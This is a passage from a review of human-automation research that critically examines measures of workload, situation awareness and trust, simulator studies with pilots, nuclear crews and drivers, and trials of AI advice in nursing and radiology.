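| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 75 | 3 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Her weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which comes to 69. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which would give her a 54. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

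The standard test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air traffic controller might have to mark every aircraft on an empty map (perception), say which are not following their instructions (understanding), and name the pairs that will come too close if they hold their course (anticipation). The experimenter then compares her answers with the simulator's record. If she places nine of twelve aircraft within the permitted margin, she scores 75% on that question.

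SAGAT needs a simulator because it requires freezing the traffic. It also tests memory, so a controller who never memorises altitudes because she can read them off the screen will do badly on a question about altitude, even if she handles the traffic well. An alternative called SPAM leaves the screens on and measures how quickly she finds the answer.

In a common trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, the operator rates twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7. The experimenter reverses the ratings of the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared this questionnaire with one based on Lee and See's theory and concluded that the two measure different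 things. Researchers change the wording to suit their experiments, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily invalidate a questionnaire.

### Signals from behaviour and the body

Questionnaires and freezes interrupt the work, so researchers have looked for signals that they can record while it continues. Each signal has more than one possible cause:

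| Signal | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| She responds slowly to a light that she should watch only when she has time | High workload | She forgot the light or thought it unimportant |
| The time between her heartbeats varies less | High workload | Physical effort or anxiety |
| She seldom looks at the automated display | High trust or low situation awareness | Something else needs her attention more |
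| She accepts most recommendations | High trust | She has no time to check them, or she checks them and they are good |

Responding to the light is a secondary task. The main task takes up part of her attention, and how quickly she responds shows how much is left.

Researchers often choose measures out of habit. In *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008) reviewed experiments from their own laboratory at MIT and found that it had often collected measures that duplicated each other and had neglected to record how operators divided their attention.

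### Workload measures that disagree

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) describes many cases where measures of workload do not rise and fall together, although they should if workload is a single quantity. In one study, people's ratings were largely independent of the readings from five bodily sensors, and those readings were largely independent of each other. In four simulation studies, on tasks such as running a nuclear plant or controlling unmanned vehicles, harder work always raised the ratings, but the bodily changes differed from task to task. Variation in the time between heartbeats, which should fall as workload rises, sometimes increased.

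Workload ratings are also poor predictors of who will perform badly. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX scores with ten measures of performance, from studies with 101 to 342 people. Only four of the ten showed a significant correlation between higher workload and worse performance. The strongest was −0.35, which would account for about 12% of the variance in performance. Among 173 people in a driving simulator, workload had almost no correlation with how fast they reacted to hazards.

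The way NASA-TLX combines its scales may weaken the link between its total score and performance. On three tasks that required sustained attention, people who reported more effort did better, while people who thought they had done badly did worse. Both answers raise the total score, so their opposite relationships with performance partly cancel out.

A workload measure can be useful even if it is only weakly linked to performance. A controller who tries harder as traffic builds up may perform as well as before but have less spare capacity, and a workload measure should show this before she starts making errors. As Matthews and colleagues point out, a measure that always matched performance would be redundant. Disagreement between ratings and bodily signals is harder to excuse, because researchers use both to measure workload.

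### What operators know about their own awareness

Operators usually don't know what they have missed, so they may rate their own situation awareness too highly. In three experiments, Walker, Stanton and Young (2008, *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)*) varied how much feedback drivers got from their vehicles. Drivers' answers to questions about the situation, and analysis of what they said as they drove, suggested that trends in vehicle design tended to reduce situation awareness. The drivers' own ratings did not agree with these measures, and they seemed unaware of what they were missing.

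A further problem with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a popular self-rating scale, is that its score depends partly on workload. The score is the operator's rating of her understanding, minus the demands on her attention, plus the attention she has available. If she rates these at 15, 10 and 18, her score is 23. If the demands rise to 18 and nothing else changes, her score falls to 15, although she reports understanding the situation just as well. A researcher who finds that SART scores fall as workload rises may therefore have found only a property of the formula.

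Workload and situation awareness seem to be linked when researchers measure them separately. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (2024), Endsley, Dixon and colleagues found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased among people using unmanned vehicles for an inspection.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low, so people who say they trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

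*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a newer study of AI advice, reports similar results. Depending on the condition, 38% to 44% of participants went from approving an expert's opinion to rejecting it after talking to an AI system. Trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust in the experiment that predicted reliance, and it did so only weakly (standardised coefficient 0.21). The participant's opinion before the conversation was a much stronger predictor (0.48).

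People sometimes even rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI, citing made-up facts and poor mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but relied on them little, because social barriers discouraged them from asking, while AI was easy to approach. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and past experience as other influences on reliance.

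The correlation could be weak even if every operator acted strictly on her trust. In the earlier example about when checking is worthwhile, the operator should check everything if reliability is below about 99.3% and nothing if it is above. She should therefore keep checking if her estimate of reliability rises from 70% to 99%, but stop if it rises from 99% to 99.9%. A seven-point questionnaire would probably detect the first change and miss the second.

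People may also use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 6. Comparing each person with herself avoids this, which may be why Griffiths and colleagues found effects when a student's trust rose above her own average. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found that a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance on AI advice. The paper instead asks for a trust rating after each decision and compares it with what the person does on the next one.

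### Estimating all three states at once

A system that adjusts to its operator would need to estimate the operator's state without stopping to ask. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate all three states together. Fifteen people each docked a simulated spacecraft twelve times. Each time, they steered for 50 seconds, then had 20 seconds to choose between two voltage settings. An automated system recommended a setting and was right nine times out of twelve. A gauge gave them a second, noisy source of information.

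The researchers chose one action to represent each state. For trust it was how long a participant took to confirm the voltage, for workload how long a signal light stayed on before she responded, and for situation awareness the share of fuel and distance readings that she called out on time. After each docking, participants filled in questionnaires, including SART and the trust scale by Jian and colleagues. Statistical models then tried to predict the answers of a person whose data they had not used:

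| | Action alone | With task information | With personal background too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Situation awareness | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Workload, within one point on a ten-point scale | 56% | 71% | 75% |

In the first two rows, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The actions alone barely predicted trust or situation awareness. Most of the improvement came from facts such as how hard the docking was, how well the participant steered and what they thought of automation beforehand. The best model of situation awareness for a new person did not use the callouts. Adding personal background made that model worse, probably because fifteen people are too few to show which personal details matter.

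Kintz and colleagues concluded that such models can estimate workload, trust and situation awareness accurately. This overstates the results for trust and situation awareness, where even the best models removed only about half of the prediction error. The models were also trained to predict questionnaire answers, so even a perfect model would reproduce an operator's mistaken belief that she understands the situation. A system that relied on it might not help her when she needed it.

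### The folk-model dispute

In 2002 and 2004, Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel criticised all three concepts as "folk models", everyday ideas with scientific-sounding names. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example. They argued that a folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure. They also argued that nobody can refute such a model and that people apply it to situations it was not designed for. They wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on how people perform. On that approach, an investigator would write that a pilot did not look at the altimeter for 40 seconds, without calling him complacent.

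Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, replied that many experiments support the concepts. Researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and distinguish it from performance. For example, an operator can understand a situation perfectly and still press the wrong button, or misunderstand it and get the right result by luck. They also rejected the claim that the concepts can't be refuted. The experiment with Army aviators also suggests that the three states are separate.

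*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, which would account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. A correlation may understate a curved relationship, such as the one found in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021).

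Whether results like these count against the theory depends on how its supporters treat them. Endsley's review reported a much higher average correlation, about 0.46. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) showed that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. In a typical study, which had 24 participants, a correlation had to be at least about 0.27 to be included. When all 241 results from 38 of the reviewed papers were included, the average fell to 0.29.

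Endsley also gave a paper full marks for predicting performance if even one of its results was significant, and a typical paper reported three. If the three results were independent, a paper would have about a 14% chance of full marks even if situation awareness had no effect, and about a 79% chance if the true correlation were 0.29.

Endsley's reason was that not all situation awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is sensible, since knowing the wind direction won't help a controller read back a call sign. But a researcher has to decide which awareness is relevant before she sees the results. If she explains every weak result afterwards by saying the awareness was irrelevant, Dekker and Hollnagel are right that nothing could refute the theory.

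### "The crew lost situation awareness"

Suppose an aircraft descends past the altitude where it should have levelled off, and investigators conclude that the crew lost situation awareness. If their only evidence is that the aircraft went too low, the conclusion adds nothing, because it would apply to any crew who went too low unintentionally, whatever the reason. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) describes lost situation awareness as the difference between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now, a form of the hindsight that affects accident reports in general. He also repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning about a circular argument, in which the crew lost situation awareness because they were complacent, and the evidence that they were complacent is that they lost situation awareness.

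Accidents are commonly blamed on a loss of situation awareness. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that named a lack of situation awareness as the leading cause. This explanation can also harm people. Dekker describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people.

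One defence of these scores is that they only need to predict, not describe anything in the operator's mind. A workload score that predicts errors could justify giving a controller a break even if nobody knew exactly what it measured. Dekker considers this an excuse, because courts and investigators treat concepts like workload as real causes. He is right about accident reports, because a score that predicts errors in a simulator is not evidence about a crew whose awareness nobody measured.

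Saying that the crew "lost situation awareness" can still become an explanation if it is made more specific. Investigators would have to specify what the crew got wrong and when, for example that 20 seconds before the target altitude the crew believed the autopilot would level off, when it would not. They would need evidence other than the descent itself, such as what the crew said or which settings they chose. They would also have to explain why the crew were wrong, perhaps because two modes looked alike on the display, and why the crew would have acted differently if they had known. At Strasbourg, investigators thought two explanations quite probable: the crew had the wrong mode in mind, or they knew the mode and dialled in the wrong number. "Lost situation awareness" would fit both, but a clearer mode label might have helped only in the first case.

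An explanation this specific can be tested on other crews. Suppose that 20 crews fly the same descent in a simulator, and experimenters freeze the simulation to question them. They find that 12 crews know the autopilot will not level off. When the simulation resumes, 11 of those 12 level off in time, but only two of the other eight do, making 13 in all. Engineers then change the display, and 18 of 20 new crews know. If ignorance caused the failures, about 17 of the new crews should level off in time. If only 13 did, that would be evidence against the explanation. The experimenters would also need crews who fly without a freeze, because the questions might alert people to the problem.

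## Simulator studies with pilots, plant operators and drivers

Experiments with real crews rarely produce results as clear as those of that imaginary one. Professionals are busy and expensive, so researchers have tested most theories about automation on students. One of the best-known theories is the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Researchers still dispute whether this holds for experienced professionals.

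### The trade-off in 18 experiments

The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that a taller tree has further to fall. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked both the degrees of automation and the results within each experiment, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

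| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results match the direction the theory predicts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The improvement in routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the drop in situation awareness narrowly met it.

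Tau also describes only the order of the results, so an experiment in which people took half a second longer to recover counts as much as one in which they took a minute longer. Because the researchers treated any difference that was not significant as a tie, a small experiment could easily score 0 even if automation had a real effect.

The situation awareness figure also combines experiments that measured awareness differently. In some, researchers tested what people knew. In others, they counted errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so those experiments can't show that lost awareness causes errors.

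The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the landing assistant, this is the step from marking aircraft that will arrive too close together to proposing a sequence. In the six experiments that included this step, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. That agrees with Endsley and Kiris's idea that people understand a situation less well when they no longer have to decide anything. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

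### Licensed nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. They listed the results of those four and added an experiment of their own:

| Participants | Year | Routine performance (tau) | Situation awareness (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 2001 | 1 | Not reported |
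| Air traffic controllers | 2005 | 0 | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 2007 | 0 | 0 |
| Military personnel outside their own field | 2009 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 2020 | 0 | 1 |

None of these groups lost situation awareness as automation increased, and only the airline pilots clearly performed better with more of it. However, these null results are weak evidence because the 2009 experiment had only six participants and the 2007 one had three for each degree of automation. In both, people with more automation tended to do worse in difficult conditions, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

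The nuclear experiment in Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, is the most direct challenge to the idea that higher degrees of automation involve trade-offs. Eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and behaviour. They followed operating procedures, which are long checklists, with four different degrees of automation. Each scenario included a valve that stayed open when it should have closed.

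The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had a large effect, accounting for about 30% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between crews. Neither workload nor the crews' handling of the fault changed measurably. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

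### What the nuclear experiment can show

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues rejected this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, and Endsley added objections in 2024. Both considered eight crews too few. If crews' performance at two degrees of automation really differed by half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect, a standard test on eight crews would detect the difference only about 23% of the time. The difference would have to be more than twice as large for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

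Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a "no difference" result is still informative, and that they suspect the effects are trivially small outside the laboratory. They may be right, but a sample of eight crews is too small to distinguish a trivial effect from a medium one. A Bayesian analysis could show whether the experiment provides evidence against the trade-off or too little evidence either way, because it compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect of a given size.

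Endsley also doubted that the faults were surprising. A crew that had already found one stuck-open valve would probably be looking for another in the next scenario. If only the first fault surprised each crew, and the researchers spread the four degrees of automation evenly across the crews' first scenarios, just two crews met a surprising fault at each degree.

The result for situation awareness needs a different explanation, because a small sample makes it harder to find an effect, and this experiment found one. Endsley blamed the questionnaire, in which crews rated how important eight plant readings had been after each scenario had ended. By then they might have worked out what had happened, even if they had been confused during the scenario. She and Wickens's group also objected that nobody had validated the questionnaire. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that no measure of situation awareness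 is well enough validated for work of this kind. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about validation, but it doesn't address the one about timing.

The operators themselves were less positive about the automation. As it did more, they reported cooperating with it less well and feeling more out of the loop. Wickens's group thought these ratings deserved more weight. Such ratings are weak evidence about situation awareness, but if they were wrong here, the operators must have underrated themselves.

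Both sides could also be partly right. Endsley argued that automation can improve people's awareness by freeing their attention, until other tasks take up that attention. The nuclear crews had no competing task. If she is right, they should lose their advantage when they also have to coordinate, say, a maintenance team. Researchers could test this, as long as they make the prediction before seeing the results.

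Wickens's group had objected to the test because the fault was in a valve and the automation itself had not failed. But Endsley considered the test realistic, since automation in real plants often works as designed when something it depends on fails.

The nuclear experiment gives designers good reason not to assume that the trade-off applies to expert crews. It doesn't rule out the trade-off, but the experiment's critics have little simulator evidence of it in nuclear control rooms.

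Even a reliable trade-off might be hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning describe airlines that once ranked levels of automation and set rules for which level pilots should use. Several dropped the idea because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer in ways that have no natural order. Similarly, the method used in the 2014 meta-analysis could not rank a system that does a lot of analysis and no acting against one that does a little of both.

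### Letting the system or the operator decide

The degree of automation can change during a task. The system decides when to take over a task or give it back in adaptive automation, while the operator decides in adaptable automation. The National Academies committee gives the example of an adaptive system in US fighter aircraft that takes over the controls if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, although pilots who rely on it may become complacent.

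An operator who decides for herself when to change the level of automation can prepare for the change, but she may be too busy to make it just when she most needs help. According to a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun that the National Academies committee cites, people generally performed better, had a lower workload and were happier when they made the decision themselves. Few experiments have compared this approach with letting the system decide. In an experiment by David Kaber and Endsley that the committee also mentions, how much the automation did mainly affected situation awareness, while how long it was in control mainly affected workload, so a designer may need to adjust them separately.

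### Army aviators and four tasks at once

Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested a compromise in which the system suggests a handover and the operator accepts or ignores it. The 24 aviators in the experiment had flown an average of about 2,600 hours. They used a desktop computer with a joystick and mouse to do the usual four tasks at once: tracking, fuel, warning lights and radio.

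The software estimated workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose automation should reduce workload most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system selected a task to return to the aviator. If handovers were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the aviator decided whether to make it. If they were forced, the system made them and the aviator could not reverse them.

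The researchers tested each kind of handover with two displays. The opaque display had only the switches. The transparent one added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits that would trigger a handover, and let aviators adjust how the system made its decisions. Every aviator did a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations, in varying order. The automation scored about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on tracking, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better.

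These are some of the average results. Higher values are better for everything except the workload rating and the time spent looking at the fuel task.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
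| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload, but this is hard to reconcile with their own averages. The aviators rated their workload about the same with both displays. Only two of the ten workload measures differed reliably, multitasking efficiency and the warning lights score, and aviators did better on both with the transparent display. The researchers had reversed these scores so that higher numbers meant higher workload, and may later have misread higher numbers as better performance. The combined statistical test can show that the displays had different effects, but not which display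 was better.

The situation awareness results have a similar problem. The aviators understood the situation better with the opaque display, as Vogl and colleagues reported. The researchers also reported better anticipation with this display, but the average anticipation score was much higher with the transparent one. One anticipation question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying or with predicting what the automation will do.

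The results for handovers are clearer. Aviators averaged 69 on the radio task with voluntary handovers and 44 when the system forced the change, possibly because those who could choose were able to finish an instruction before switching anything. Voluntary handovers also raised the average score for understanding from 0.64 to 0.84, although perception was slightly worse. Part of the gain in understanding may have come from the questions, since one was about which tasks had recently been automated, and that is easier to answer for someone who pressed the switches herself.

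Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary handovers improved the calibration of trust, based mainly on aviators spending less time looking at tasks that the automation was doing. This difference was statistically significant only for the fuel task. The aviators' stated trust and the share of time they used the automation did not differ significantly. Looking less is a sign of calibrated trust only if the automation needs less watching, but the automation was equally reliable in all four sessions. Because it scored only about 80%, an aviator who looked away more may have trusted it too much. After a forced handover, an aviator may also have to look at an automated task to find out what has changed.

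Vogl and colleagues recommended that displays normally be opaque, hiding the system's reasons unless the operator asks for them, and that handovers be voluntary except in emergencies, when the system could force them. The case for voluntary handovers is fairly good, at least when operators have time to respond to a suggestion, but the case for hiding the system's reasons is weak until someone explains the contradictions in the data. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of the information, because the transparent panel let aviators change the system's behaviour too.

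The experiment also did not test the hardest part of building adaptive automation, which is estimating workload. Its software had advance information about the tasks and could predict workload five seconds ahead. In a real cockpit, a system would have to estimate workload from signals such as heart rate and eye movements, which often give conflicting estimates. The participants were professional aviators, but tracking a circle with a joystick used little of their knowledge of flying.

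### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers get much less training than pilots, and an automated car may return control to them with little notice. In simulators, drivers usually begin to brake or steer within a few seconds of a warning. They can take longer to work out what is happening around the car, so a quick first response doesn't prove that they are ready to drive.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) warns its driver about a stationary lorry 180 metres ahead. She takes three seconds to start braking, during which the car travels 90 metres. Hard braking stops it in about another 65, so she avoids the lorry by about 25 metres. But if she needs eight seconds to find out whether the next lane is free, she can't safely steer round the lorry, because at that speed she would reach it in six. An experimenter who timed only how quickly she braked would record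 a successful takeover in three seconds, but that response would not have been enough if the road had been icy and she had needed to change lanes.

The two times are also related. Endsley cites experiments, not all of them about driving, in which people's situation awareness was correlated with how long they took to regain manual control. A driver who has kept track of the traffic has less to find out after the warning.

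A second task can remove that advantage. According to the review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), drivers who do something else while using either system are less aware of the situation than people driving manually. The review also distinguishes between the two systems: adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance but the driver still has to watch the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can look elsewhere and so has more opportunity to lose track of the traffic.

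Partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise, has produced less consistent results. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis for this reason, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. In some earlier experiments, partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while in others their workload was about the same as in manual driving. Some researchers also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

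Both findings could be true of the same driver. She may use the effort that automation saves to read a message, so her total workload stays the same while her attention to the road falls. Eye tracking would detect this change, which would not show up in a workload questionnaire.

Many driving experiments use very similar failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and classified 93 failures. Only two studies used a systemic failure, such as a faulty sensor giving the automation wrong information, which it then acts on as designed. A driver who responds well to a clear request to take over may do much worse when the car steers towards something it has misread and gives no warning.

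### Aircraft teams with a failing teammate

An operator who works in a team may be able to get missing information from a teammate. Researchers in Arizona studied this with 22 two-person teams, each with a navigator and a photographer, who had to take reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The participants, members of the public aged 18 to 36, typed messages to each other and to a pilot they believed was an AI. The pilot was an experimenter in another room, following a script. Each team did ten 40-minute missions over two days.

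In nine of the missions, the researchers introduced two failures. In the automation failure, part of the pilot's or photographer's display went blank, and that person had to get the information from a teammate. In the autonomy failure, the supposed AI misunderstood the situation. For example, it might fly on before the photographer had taken the picture or keep adjusting the altitude for the wrong target. Someone then had to notice the mistake and send a correction.

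The researchers distinguished between "pushing" information, which means offering it before anyone asks, and "pulling" it, which means asking for it. They also divided the teams into high, medium and low performers, partly by how many failures the teams had overcome. The table shows how many pushing messages each group sent per minute:

| | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
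| High performers | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Medium performers | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Low performers | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |

All three groups sent more unrequested information when something failed, but the best teams increased it most when the pilot was the problem. Someone looking at a blank screen can see that information is missing and ask for it, but a pilot that has misunderstood an instruction doesn't know what to ask for, so a teammate has to volunteer the correction. Teams also sent more unrequested information as they gained experience.

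The best teams asked more questions during autonomy failures too, although the researchers had predicted that good teams would ask fewer as they learned to anticipate what others needed. Some of these questions probably came from the automated pilot, because the researchers counted its messages as well, and one of its scripted failures was to ask the same question repeatedly.

It is less certain that pushing information made teams successful. The groups did not differ in the total number of messages they sent, so the researchers concluded that the kind of message mattered. But they measured pushing per minute of each failure, so the best teams may have had higher rates partly because they worked faster. A team that sends four useful messages and solves the problem in two minutes scores 2.0, while a team that sends four but takes three minutes scores 1.3. Researchers could test whether pushing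 helps by training some teams to volunteer information and comparing them with teams without this training.

### What professionals add, and what eight crews can miss

Professionals know from years of experience how a plant or aircraft behaves, so they may notice that a pressure reading is wrong even if the automation reports nothing. Studies of students with a few hours of training can't show whether such knowledge protects people from the effects of automation, or whether long experience with reliable systems makes them check less. Studies of professionals can show this only if the task uses their expertise. The nuclear crews worked with a realistic plant, but the Army aviators did a task that students could have learned in an afternoon.

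Professionals also learn when their equipment is likely to fail. An air traffic controller may know that a conflict detector is less reliable in certain weather and watch it more closely then. In most experiments, failures occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when. Such experiments may underestimate how well experienced operators adjust their trust.

Researchers can usually recruit more students than crews. Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students, many times the number of crews that most simulator experiments can recruit. Large samples are especially important for detecting rare mistakes. Suppose that one crew in 20 would miss a certain dangerous fault. In an experiment with eight crews, the chance that all of them would catch it is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%, so the researchers would probably conclude that the design was safe. They would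 need 59 crews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

People in simulator studies often miss the first failure of an automated system and do better on later ones, because they have started to look for them. Only the first failure resembles work with a system that almost never fails, so researchers can't get more data on such work by repeating the fault with the same crews. Even the first failure may not be a complete surprise, since professionals who come to a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

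The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws on controlled experiments with licensed operators, a database of their training sessions, and laboratory research with novices, and it acknowledges that each has weaknesses. Operators have to attend training anyway, so the NRC can collect data from many more crews than an experimenter could recruit. But crews expect faults in training, so the sessions are better evidence of how well operators deal with a problem than of how long they would take to notice it on an ordinary night shift.

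## Trials of AI advice in medicine and other skilled work

Trials of AI advice partly make up for the shortage of expert participants by having each one make many short decisions. A dermatologist can judge 16 written cases in one sitting, so a few dozen doctors can produce hundreds of decisions, and each case has a known right answer.

### Three versions of the same case

In the basic design, people judge the same cases without AI, with correct AI advice and with wrong AI advice. Researchers can then measure the help from good advice separately from the harm from bad advice. An average over all cases can hide the harm. Suppose that doctors judge 1,000 cases and an AI system is right about 900 of them:

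| | Cases | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 900 | 720 | 810 |
| AI advice wrong | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 800 | 840 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but on the cases the system gets wrong, the doctors make 70 errors instead of the 20 they would have made without it. The advice prevents 90 errors and causes 50. It does more harm than good if the errors it causes are on average more than 1.8 times as serious as the ones it prevents, which could happen if the system does worst on rare and dangerous diseases.

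Some researchers leave out the condition without AI and compare only correct advice with wrong advice. This exaggerates the harm of wrong advice, because the difference also includes the benefit of correct advice. In the table, doctors get 90% of cases right with correct advice and 30% with wrong advice, a gap of 60 percentage points, but they get 80% right without AI, so wrong advice lowers their accuracy by only 50 points. The source of the errors also matters, because errors that researchers plant can fall on any case, while a real system's errors may fall on cases that people also find hard.

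### Nurses and radiologists

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. The display always showed vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions it added an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

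According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), which the three researchers wrote, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages express the change in participants' concern ratings as a share of the gap between their ratings for emergencies and for other patients without AI. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A misleading prediction that makes her 100% worse lowers her rating for an emergency by three points, to the 4 she would normally give a patient who is fine.

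The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy, so each could in principle have made up for the other's errors. But participants followed the misleading predictions on those easy cases too. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues don't think that the participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

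The percentages describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't give the net effect of using the system. Twelve licensed nurses are also too few to show how much experience protects people. A hospital trial of CONCERN, another tool that warns of deterioration, had more favourable results. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that monitored patients were about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, and the lead researcher, Sarah Rossetti, credits such combinations of nurses and AI with saving lives. The two results are compatible because hospital outcomes correspond to the bottom row of the table above and don't show what happened to patients whom the tool wrongly rated as safe.

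An earlier experiment with radiologists suggests that experience gives some protection. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had scripted them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that they rated correctly:

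| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so they probably overstate the harm. The radiologists also had some reason to trust the system, because its early record made it look much more reliable than it was. It was right on the first ten mammograms but on only 70% of the later ones, and a system with 70% accuracy has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right.

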